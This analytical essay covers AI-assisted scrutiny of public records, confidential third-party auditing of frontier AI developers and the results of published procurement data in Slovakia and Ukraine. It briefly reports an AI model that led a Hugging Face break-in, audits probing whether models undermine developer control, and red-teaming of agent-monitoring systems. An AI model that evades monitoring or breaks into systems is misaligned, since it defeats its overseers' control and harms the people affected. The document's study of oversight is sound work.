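The most impressive results come from Brazil, where a system called Alice flags suspicious tenders for government auditors. The OECD's *AI in Government* reports that Alice has led to the cancellation of contracts worth billions. Chile's purchasing agency also uses language models to look for irregularities, according to the OECD. Sceptics can accept both examples. Alice's warnings go to people whose job is to investigate, so Brazil made records easier to read within a system that already had enforcement powers.

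An outsider's tool in Portugal is a better test of what the public can do. The Portugal Post (2026) reported in May that, by the developer's own figures, the tool covered more than 2 million records and had flagged contracts worth over €110 billion. The project sensibly describes its output as "cases for journalists and auditors to investigate, not conclusions." But the flagged contracts are worth roughly a third of Portugal's annual economic output, and no newsroom or audit office could investigate more than a small fraction of them.

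The people who run such tools seldom publish error rates, so it is hard to tell how many of these flags are right. The account of the Kazakh system mentions only "acceptable accuracy". A useful report would give both the share of real flaws that the tool misses and the share of sound records that it flags. To measure both, someone has to check a random sample of records by hand, including ones the tool did not flag.

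False alarms matter because most records are probably sound. Suppose the 1,000 flawed records in the example are among 10,000 in total. An AI system reads them all, detects half the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,000 sound records, producing 500 correct flags and 900 false ones. An office that picks 50 of these flags at random will reach about 18 real flaws and, at the same 14% rate, correct two or three, compared with seven when human readers sent it 50 genuine findings. A better model would help, and so would ranking the flags so that investigators see the largest and most certain cases first.

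The best-documented failure involved an AI tool that an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, built in 2025 to identify contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica found that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the instructions did not define key terms such as "core medical/benefits". ProPublica reported that the engineer admitted this had caused errors but said the department's staff later corrected them.

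The tool used cheap models that were already outdated, so its mistakes don't show how accurate AI is in late 2026. Current models can read a whole contract, but they would still struggle if told to find "necessary" consultants without an explanation of what makes one necessary.

What happened next shows the limits of better reading. The government had not disclosed that AI was helping to choose the contracts, and the public learned of the errors because reporters obtained the code, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Members of Congress then asked which contracts the department had cancelled. They said they received incomplete and inaccurate lists despite repeated requests, ProPublica reports. Democratic members of a Senate committee did their own count and found 655 cancelled contracts. If members of Congress have trouble getting a complete and accurate list, a citizen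 with a good AI model is unlikely to do better.

In the earlier formula, AI lowers c, the effort of reading, and increasingly raises p, the chance of finding a flaw, because a strong model can supply expertise as well as read large numbers of records. It does not directly change q or b. No model can recover a losing bid that officials never published, or determine from a contract whether the builder laid the road. The people under scrutiny can also adapt. Fox notes that when villagers in India and Indonesia began checking for stolen wages, corrupt officials seem to have switched to padding the bills for materials. An official who knows the 43 warning signs can use an AI model to help write a tender that avoids them.

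AI's ability to read records quickly may matter less for what AI companies publish now than for what they would publish under a plan like total research transparency. A specialist can read all the system cards that even a large developer releases, and the problem with OpenAI's biology tests was not a lack of readers. But only AI could get through complete research logs.

### What would prove the sceptics wrong

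Researchers could test the sceptics' claim by taking several hundred public bodies that already publish their contracts and choosing half at random. AI would read every contract from that half and send the findings to the usual journalists and officials, with no added investigators or penalties. After a year, independent auditors would check a sample of contracts from both groups. If corrections rose several-fold in the AI-read group, the shortage of readers was the main problem and AI can largely fix it. If the findings went unanswered, the sceptics were right about where the process fails. The auditors would also have to compare how many flaws arose in each group, in case the AI readers deterred some.

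A more direct refutation would be good evidence that publishing records improves conduct even where no group has organised to read them and no authority has gained new powers. Studies of government purchasing have looked for this effect, and some found none. Download counts, a long list of flags or a single famous scandal would not settle the question.

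## The case for giving selected inspectors confidential access

Some people respond to the problem of unread records by arguing that AI companies should show a few qualified outsiders nearly everything, instead of showing everyone a little more. An inspector who can question staff, repeat tests and search internal logs may learn things about a model that readers of its system card could not. The access has to be confidential because some of the material would help attackers or competitors.

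Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out this position in detail in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims," together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, including its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Checking claims alone would not be enough, because a company that claimed very little could easily pass. The auditor does this work using "deep, secure access to non-public information."

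Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. These organizations now carry out such assessments and would benefit if companies adopted the paper's proposals.

### Why public documents cannot settle a safety claim

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help with a cyberattack. To judge that figure, a reader needs to know how the testers worded the requests, how often they tried each one, and whether customers would get the same safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the results would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad ones. Withheld results are the hardest problem for an outsider, because careful reading can't uncover a test the company left out. An auditor can ask for a list of every test and search the company's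 records to check it.

Supporters of total research transparency would publish the missing details, but Brundage and colleagues reply that many of these are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives similar reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some of the information relevant to its safety work "could be useful to malicious actors," and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The security reason is stronger than the commercial one, because instructions for getting around a model's safeguards are dangerous to publish whoever owns them, while secrecy about training methods also protects the company's lead.

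Inspectors with inside access can also examine earlier stages of a model's development. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. Much of the danger also depends on company procedures that testing the model alone won't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware, security and decision-making.

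One paper grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The paper proposes the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

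A favourable audit today therefore assumes that the company is not hiding anything serious, which is what a suspicious public would most like an auditor to establish. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models, and they want each audit to state the conditions under which it lapses.

### Who is inside the companies, and on what terms

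In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded assessors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

The team has six members. Anthropic gives them laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment staff. It encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, and it compares the team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement.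 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are much better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August 2026 report, discloses that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

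OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations on November 16. A six-person team from Apollo Research has four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

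Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire looks more like a consultant than an inspector, since OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Transluce's published terms are the most detailed of the four, so the table compares them with METR's at Anthropic. The entry on METR's pay comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and covers an assessment METR finished in October. The Transluce entries come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the one on delays comes from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

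| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each embedded staff member |
| Who pays | METR took no payment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on any further requests |
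| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | It ends after six weeks; both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

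The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit because outsiders know least about these models, which included the one that led the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce will study at least one of them but can report its findings only to OpenAI, including a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Money seems a smaller problem than one might expect, at least for now. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But assessors who refuse a company's fees must find funds elsewhere, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for funding them. Accenture also makes its money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not want a reputation for embarrassing AI developers. To deal with such conflicts, Brundage and colleagues recommend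 mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

Control over access is harder to fix by contract. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Banks are different because they cannot expel their examiners. Expelling METR would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but a company could also gradually make access less useful without expelling anyone. METR's right to describe the conditions it works under would help expose that.

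### What the access has produced

The clearest example of a correction is from October 2026, when METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in OpenAI's oversight of its own AI agents and OpenAI widened that oversight.

METR found a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. The company's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the work a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been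 more informative than "less than two."

This example shows what deeper access can add. The public sentence was defensible, so even an expert would have had no reason to question it without seeing the private version.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point, whether the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

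An earlier review seems to have changed what the public could read. METR (2026), in its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, expected the company to revise the public version along the lines the review described. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's own *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, gives a less encouraging picture of inside access. METR had to justify its questions in advance, the answers passed through lawyers, and only a small group could discuss the findings until the redactions were final. Lawyers tend to remove loose remarks, which investigators often need to work out where to look next. And when fewer colleagues can discuss a finding, they are less likely to catch a mistake in it.

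Employee-like access should ease the first two problems, since an assessor can question an engineer without going through lawyers first. METR's next large assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), involved much closer access. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

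METR could freely state its main judgments about risk, but the public saw little of the evidence for them because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced narrow categories for redaction in October, and the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's later reports will show how much difference those categories make.

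### When employees talk to evaluators

Documents contain only what people chose to write down, so inspectors also depend on employees to explain what was left out. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can do so.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says the company's stated objection was to the manner of communication with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

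Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI could have a sound reason to punish careless handling of secrets even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is right, other employees who cannot tell helping an evaluator from mishandling information will probably say less. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

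Five weeks later, OpenAI's agreements with assessors included rules on such conversations. According to Apollo Research's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

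The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story. It may even protect them, because a published finding would rest on a document or an official statement rather than a remark that managers could trace to one person. But if the assessor cannot find other evidence for a true and damaging remark, it may never reach the public, and the employee would then have taken a risk for nothing. It would help to guarantee in writing that staff can answer any assessor's question without being punished, and to let assessors talk to them without managers knowing who had spoken.

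### Trusting an inspector whose evidence is secret

A member of the public who reads a confidential inspector's verdict has to decide how much to believe it. Suppose that people think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw. An inspector who finds and reports a share s of serious flaws, and never raises a false alarm, then publishes a clean report. If f is the original chance of a flaw, the chance that one remains is:

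f(1 − s) / (f(1 − s) + 1 − f)

If a rigorous inspector who catches 80% of serious flaws finds none, the chance that one exists falls from 20% to about 5%. With a lenient inspector who catches 20%, it falls only to about 17%. If the public considers the two kinds of inspector equally likely, it should put the chance at about 11%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how secrecy weakens even an excellent inspector's verdict. Readers who see only the verdict have to discount it because they can't examine the evidence, which might show that the work was rigorous.

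Critical findings are easier to believe than favorable ones, because an inspector who depends on a company for access has little to gain by inventing faults in it. METR's view that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold therefore deserves some weight even without the underlying data. Still, people who work on AI risk may be inclined to see danger. METR's estimate of the speed-up also partly suited Anthropic, whose chief executive was already citing faster progress as a reason to slow the industry down.

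The doubts about METR concern its independence as well as its evidence. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants. METR also acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and many of those people know each other, so strict rules on independence might leave nobody to do the work. This makes it more important that people outside this group can check the inspectors' work.

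Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, accepts much of this criticism in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thinks outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Publication also shows rival companies how to copy safety methods that work. It brings in scientists who could be harmed by a disaster but would gain less than company employees from moving faster.

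Cotra also questions whether "verification" is the right goal yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are often too vague to prove or disprove. The more urgent job is to produce better evidence. This is a reasonable objection to the auditing proposal. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own policy, but nobody can confirm that a model is safe if scientists have not agreed on how to measure safety.

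METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that access and publication can be combined. METR withheld its prompts and code but, in Cotra's view, published enough that a careful reader's interpretation is "about as good as mine." Readers of the Anthropic assessment could judge much less for themselves. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, so readers had to trust METR's judgment on the evidence that was hardest to interpret.

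A committee of the British Parliament tried to see more of METR's report. In November its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the report and its redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

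Assessors can make secrecy more tolerable by telling readers what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to do this "meta-transparency." METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are and may ask about them, as Byrne did. An assessor can also judge the redactions, as METR (2025) did when it found Anthropic's cuts to an earlier report justified on balance. But the public must then trust the assessor's judgment of the redactions as well as its findings.

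It would be better if a regulator or a state audit office could read the evidence in confidence and say whether it supported the conclusions. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee that belongs to the foundation linked to OpenAI, so the committee is not much of an outside check. Having several assessors in one company helps only if they examine the same question, and OpenAI has mostly given its four assessors different questions. A regulator or audit office could also take up problems that outsiders found, as Peru's state auditor did when it was paired with a campaign group.

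Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors," modelled on the American body that oversees auditors of public companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw the accreditation of an auditor who did poor work. This would give the public a reason to trust an auditor's verdict without seeing all the evidence. But it would discipline only the auditors. AI companies could still ignore a sound finding unless a regulator or a court had the power to make them act on it.

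## Who used published government contracts, what they found and what followed

Slovakia has published its government contracts since 2011 and Ukraine since 2016. Campaign groups in both countries tracked who used the records, what those users reported and, less completely, what officials did about it. In Britain, by contrast, officials were late to publish many of the contracts for protective equipment bought during the pandemic, and the public learned some of the most important facts in other ways.

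Most of the Slovak and Ukrainian figures come from the groups that pressed for publication or do the monitoring, or from their funders. These organisations want to show that publication works, so their less favourable figures are easier to trust than their success stories.

### Slovakia

Slovak officials have a strong reason to publish contracts, because a contract takes effect only once it is online and is invalid if it isn't published within three months of signing. *Open Contracting and Procurement in Slovakia* (Clare, Sangokoya and colleagues, 2016) counts more than 780,000 contracts on the central register from 2011 to 2014. Municipalities published another 1.2 million.

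Most of these contracts were too small to interest a national newspaper. About a quarter were worth more than €1,000, and only 3% more than €100,000. That 3% came to about 6,000 contracts a year in the central register, few enough for a couple of organised groups to screen with software. Almost half of all published contracts were amendments, framework agreements or barter deals with only a nominal value, according to Open Society Foundations' *Once Riddled with Corruption, Slovakia Sets a New Standard for Transparency*.

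FOCUS (2015), a polling firm working for Transparency International Slovakia, asked about 1,000 adults in February 2015 whether they had ever looked at a public contract or invoice online. It found that 11% had and 87% had not. In answer to a separate question, 8% said they had done so in the previous 12 months. The 11% is the best-known figure for readership, but sources interpret it differently. The Center for Global Development and The Living Library's *Who knew contracts could be so interesting?* correctly treat it as the share of adults who had looked at any time since 2011. Clare and colleagues instead write that 11% of the population used the register in its first year, and about 8% a year after that.

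This correction makes the public's interest look weaker. FOCUS had asked the same question in January 2012, when the law was a year old, and 9% had looked. Three years later, after more than a million more contracts had been published, the share was only two percentage points higher, a difference that could be sampling error. Just over half of those who had looked had done so only once. FOCUS concluded that the public remained uninterested, and suggested that many people did not know they could look.

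Still, 11% is a lot of people for such dry documents. Only 4% of those polled had ever used Slovakia's freedom of information law, which was a decade older. About 2% of adults, or roughly 90,000 people, had looked at contracts or invoices more than five times. University graduates were about twice as likely as the average adult to have looked at all.

Website figures suggest that most visits were brief. The official register and a more usable site run by two campaign groups together drew about 54,000 visits a month, a third more than in 2012. The average visit lasted 1 minute 44 seconds, long enough to look up a price but not to study a complicated contract. About 2% of visits, or roughly 1,100 a month, lasted more than ten minutes. One visitor in five was returning, but Maria Zuffova, a researcher at the Slovak Governance Institute, told Clare and colleagues that many of them could be officials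 uploading files rather than watchdogs.

The readers who mattered most had a particular reason to look at the contracts. In *Procurement Disclosure in the Slovak Republic*, Furnas describes journalists, campaign groups, local activists and firms that had lost a tender. Robert Kičina, the head of a business association, said that companies could now look up a tender with suspicious conditions and send it to the media. He called this "the only mechanism that works in Slovakia." The losing firm gets an ally without paying for a lawsuit, and the journalist gets a tip from someone who understands the trade.

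Press coverage of government purchasing rose by about a quarter, from 1,398 stories in 2007–2010 to 1,765 in 2011–2014. Publishing the contracts probably contributed, since reporters came to use the register routinely. But some of the extra stories might have appeared without it, because a separate scandal also put corruption in the news. In December 2011 tens of thousands of Slovaks protested after leaked documents showed politicians and business figures sharing out kickbacks and jobs.

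Readers of Slovakia's published contracts found problems ranging from petty extravagance to serious overcharging. The Center for Global Development mentions hospital CT scanners bought at double the normal price from a shell company linked to a senior politician. Officials cancelled contracts for expensive seafood, cognac and luxury cars after the media noticed them. Slovakia has good figures on readership, but the evidence of results is limited to examples, because nobody seems to have counted how many suspicious contracts readers reported or what share of them officials changed.

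The largest saving that Clare and colleagues describe came before the reform. In 2007 the construction ministry advertised a contract for legal and publicity services on a notice board. One consortium bid, and the state agreed to pay it €120 million over nine years. A news outlet discovered the deal nearly a year after the signing. Campaigners then went to court to get the documents and sent a report to the European Union's anti-fraud office. The minister cancelled the contract under this pressure in 2009, after the state had paid up to €12 million.

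The 2011 law would have let anyone read that contract before it took effect, which might have saved the €12 million as well. But the case also shows that determined journalists could stop a huge contract without a public register if courts and an authority outside the country supported them. Still, nobody had gone to prison or paid a fine by 2015.

Readers of the register often lacked the facts they needed. One study estimated that about 10% of contracts were missing at least one key item. Another found that a quarter had no stated subject, 12% lacked price information and 4% hid the other party's name. The two studies must have used different standards, but by either count many contracts were hard to check. Officials also published amendments without linking them to the original contract, so a reader could see a price rise without knowing what the state had first agreed to pay. The Center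 for Global Development adds that some contracts changed or disappeared without notice.

Parliament and ministries also narrowed the law. As early as May 2011, a temporary directive excused local authorities from publishing contracts of €1,000 or less and set a limit of €3,000 for other government institutions, according to The Slovak Spectator (2011). That limit did not last, but by 2015 the law had about 20 other exemptions. State companies no longer had to publish contracts in their core business. The highway authority could keep its land purchases private, and public broadcasters could withhold their contracts with artists. Bratislava's airport had argued that Ryanair, its biggest customer, might leave if the airport revealed their pricing agreement. Some of these exemptions make commercial sense, but land purchases by a highway authority are an obvious opportunity for corruption.

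#### Punishment

Campaigners said that officials usually went unpunished after the press exposed them. Peter Kunder of the Fair Play Alliance blamed this on weak police, courts and public pressure more than on any lack of published information.

A wave of arrests in 2020 included former leaders of the police, the judiciary and state institutions. Gabriel Šípoš of Transparency International Slovakia attributed the arrests largely to the aftermath of the 2018 murders of the journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová. The murders changed the country's politics, and voters elected a government that had promised to fight corruption. In The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia's big step forward in transparency is not enough* (2021), Šípoš said that earlier transparency reforms had also played a part. That is reasonable, since a decade of stories about contracts may have prepared the public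 to care, but it would overstate the register's role to say that the arrests resulted from people reading it.

Šípoš, who had campaigned for published contracts for more than a decade, also called a whistleblower "the most effective person in the whole process." Without one, watchdogs and police can only look at data from outside and hope to find something that confirms a suspicion.

Slovakia rose from 66th in Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index in 2011 to 54th in 2014, but has since fallen back. In the 2025 index, published in February 2026, it came 61st of 182 countries with 48 points out of 100, according to Transparency International Slovakia's *Slovakia falls again in corruption perception ranking*. It had lost 14 places since the current government took office. The government rejected this as "politicising of the issue of corruption without facts," according to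 TASR's *Government Office Objects to Conclusions of TI's Corruption Perceptions Index*.

Neither the rise in the index nor its later fall deserves much weight as evidence about the register. Advocates once cited the rise in the register's favor, and by the same reasoning the fall would count against it. But the index measures perceptions of corruption, and people may perceive more of it when the press has better material. In the FOCUS poll, perceptions and reported bribery moved in opposite directions. Between 2012 and 2015, the share of Slovaks who thought bribery was very widespread in courts and prosecutors' offices rose from 52% to 62%. Over the same period, the share who admitted having bribed a public servant in the previous three years fell from 21% to 15%, continuing a decline that had begun long before the register. Bidding data, which researchers have used to estimate the reform's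 effect, are a more direct measure.

### Ukraine

Ukraine's electronic purchasing system, Prozorro, lets readers follow a purchase from the plan and tender through the bids and contract to any later changes. A reader who acts quickly can therefore object before the state has spent the money.

When Prozorro launched in 2016, Transparency International Ukraine ran a three-month trial with six campaign groups. Some groups checked 50 purchases and others 2,000, although they had similar experience, staff and money. They meant different things by checking. Some studied each contract and reported violations to the authorities, while others skimmed as many tenders as they could. None had kept detailed records of what they had examined or found, so nobody could say which approach worked better.

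The organisation responded by opening DOZORRO, a monitoring platform, in November 2016. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *How do you build a network of citizen corruption fighters?*, the platform shows campaign groups the riskiest tenders and any complaints from businesses. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) describes a method based on 40 risk indicators. After checking a tender, a group records either a violation from a standard list or that it found none. It first contacts the public body making the purchase about any violation and, if that fails, writes to auditors or law enforcement. It uploads every letter and reply, so anyone can see which authorities ignored a complaint.

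DOZORRO also tried to give readers a personal reason to do the work. Groups earned "coins" for each tender they checked, each letter they sent and each success, and could exchange them for T-shirts, magazine subscriptions or places at conferences. The organisers shared grant money with the groups and published a profile of each one, including its wins and losses, which donors could compare. Awarding coins for every tender may have encouraged some quick, shallow checks, but the public record of outcomes would have made it fairly easy to notice a group that did little else.

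The platform's organisers also trained an AI system on the judgment of experienced monitors. Volunteers compared pairs of tenders and chose the more suspicious one. From their choices, the system learned how much weight to give each warning sign. The team reported a marked improvement in spotting risky tenders, especially those involving collusion between bidders.

#### From users to fixes

By 2020 more than 100,000 people used DOZORRO each month, but only about 25 organisations were actively monitoring purchases. Many others used Ukraine's purchasing data for commercial or administrative purposes. Transparency International Ukraine counts more than 30,000 buyers, suppliers and others who analyse the market each year. A supplier might check what its competitors charge, or a city might monitor the hundreds of enterprises it owns. These uses keep the data in demand even when nobody is looking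 for corruption.

Over three years the campaign groups registered violations in 30,014 tenders worth about $4 billion. They prompted audits, investigations or other official action in 19,574 of these tenders (65%), and helped get violations fixed in 4,215 (14%), worth about $500 million. The organisers admitted they did not know whether the official action would lead to anything.

These are high numbers for a few dozen groups, which together registered about 10,000 tenders a year, but they are a small part of Ukrainian purchasing, which runs to more than a million procedures a year. The gap between 65% and 14% reflects that officials usually opened some kind of process after a complaint, but the process did not usually produce a correction.

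*Public Procurement Monitoring Ecosystem*, an undated set of slides by Kozlovtseva, an official at Transparency International Ukraine, gives a similar picture. It lists more than 30,000 violations, more than 35,000 appeals to oversight bodies, 3,700 "wins" and 48 criminal proceedings. The groups sent more than one appeal per violation and had about one win for every eight violations. Publicity alone sometimes worked. The price of masks ordered by the railway fell by 99.5% after an investigation appeared, which suggests that the original price was either grossly inflated or a mistake.

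Open Government Partnership's *Empowering Citizen Watchdogs* gives a much higher success rate. It mentions 14,000 feedback reports and then states that around 50% of "these cases" had been resolved. The figure appears to come from Open Contracting Partnership's earlier *Learning insights* (2018). There, the 14,000 reports are comments that visitors had left on the platform, and the 50% refers to a separate group of just over 5,000 suspicious cases that campaign groups had found in six months.

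Buyers changed the tender in just over 1,200 of those 5,000 cases, or about 25%, which is the figure to compare with 14%. These made up about half of the cases counted as "resolved". The other resolved cases left the tender unchanged.

The gap between 25% and 14% still needs explaining. If both counts use the same definition and the 5,000 early cases are part of the 30,014, the groups got only about 12% of the remaining cases fixed. The buyers who were easiest to persuade may have changed first, officials may have grown used to ignoring complaints, or the organisers may have become stricter about what they counted as a fix. Five thousand cases in six months is the same rate as 30,000 in three years, so the number of cases did not surge.

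#### Auditors and prosecutors

DOZORRO's most important success may have been changing how government auditors worked. The State Audit Service used to check fewer than 3,000 tenders a year with about 200 staff, and published little about how it chose them. Campaigners pressed it to select tenders by risk and record each step online, as their own groups did, and parliament wrote data-based monitoring into law. By 2019 the service was checking almost 9,000 tenders a year. It checked nearly 11,000 in 2025, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Public procurement 2025*.

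The outsiders tested a method on public data, showed that it worked and persuaded an official body, which had more staff and legal powers, to copy it. A count of fixed tenders does not include this kind of change.

The official auditors also had trouble getting buyers to correct violations. Transparency International Ukraine's *Auditors verify fewer than 2% of tenders in Prozorro* covers their work from September 2018 to December 2019. The auditors found violations in 92% of the tenders they checked, but in 61% of cases the buyers ignored their demands or met only some of them. That implies buyers complied fully in about 39% of cases, compared with the campaign groups' 14%. The comparison is rough because the two rates cover different kinds of violation, but it suggests that official powers help a lot and still leave most problems at least partly uncorrected.

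Criminal cases move more slowly. Police and prosecutors opened 41 criminal proceedings in 2023 after appeals from DOZORRO, according to Transparency International Ukraine. All but one concerned inflated prices. By spring 2024 prosecutors had sent 2 of the 41 to court and closed 5 because they found no crime. The other 34 were still under investigation.

This result may not be final, since such cases can take two years or more to reach a court. The 41 were also 5% of all procurement cases opened in Ukraine that year, a respectable share for one campaign project. Every step of a purchase is public, but the outcome of a criminal case about it is hard to trace. Ukraine records criminal sentences by article of the criminal code and does not say which ones involve public purchasing, so there are no official figures for convictions in this field.

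#### Results in 2025 and 2026

DOZORRO now reports its results mainly in money. Transparency International Ukraine's *DOZORRO turns 9* (2025) says the monitoring saved UAH 1.4 billion, or roughly $33 million, in the year to November 2025. The organization's *A year of impact and strategic change*, which covers a slightly different period, gives UAH 1.1 billion and 14 new criminal proceedings for 2025. Either total is far more than a small monitoring team costs, but only a little over 0.1% of the UAH 917 billion that passed through Ukraine's purchasing market in 2023.

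Transparency International Ukraine reported further savings of UAH 186 million in the first quarter of 2026 (*DOZORRO saved UAH 186 million for the budget*, 2026) and a total of more than UAH 383 million by the end of June (*In six months, DOZORRO helped the state save over UAH 383 million*, 2026). It reported another UAH 184.2 million in July, of which UAH 161.1 million came from buyers reducing the value of a contract.

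Monitors now usually compare the prices of building materials in a contract with what shops charge, and send the buyer their calculations. In one contract for a school shelter in Kyiv, they found cable clamps at 500 times the market price. The buyer ignored the monitors until they complained to the ombudsman, who issued an official report. The buyer then cut the contract by UAH 16 million, the amount of the suspected overpayment.

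December 2025 shows how the money adds up. Transparency International Ukraine reports savings of UAH 239.7 million that month:

| How the saving arose | UAH million |
|---|---|
| Buyers reduced the contract value | 152.3 |
| Buyers cancelled a purchase and did not re-announce it | 66.5 |
| The parties terminated the contract | 8.0 |
| Law enforcement opened criminal proceedings | 12.9 |

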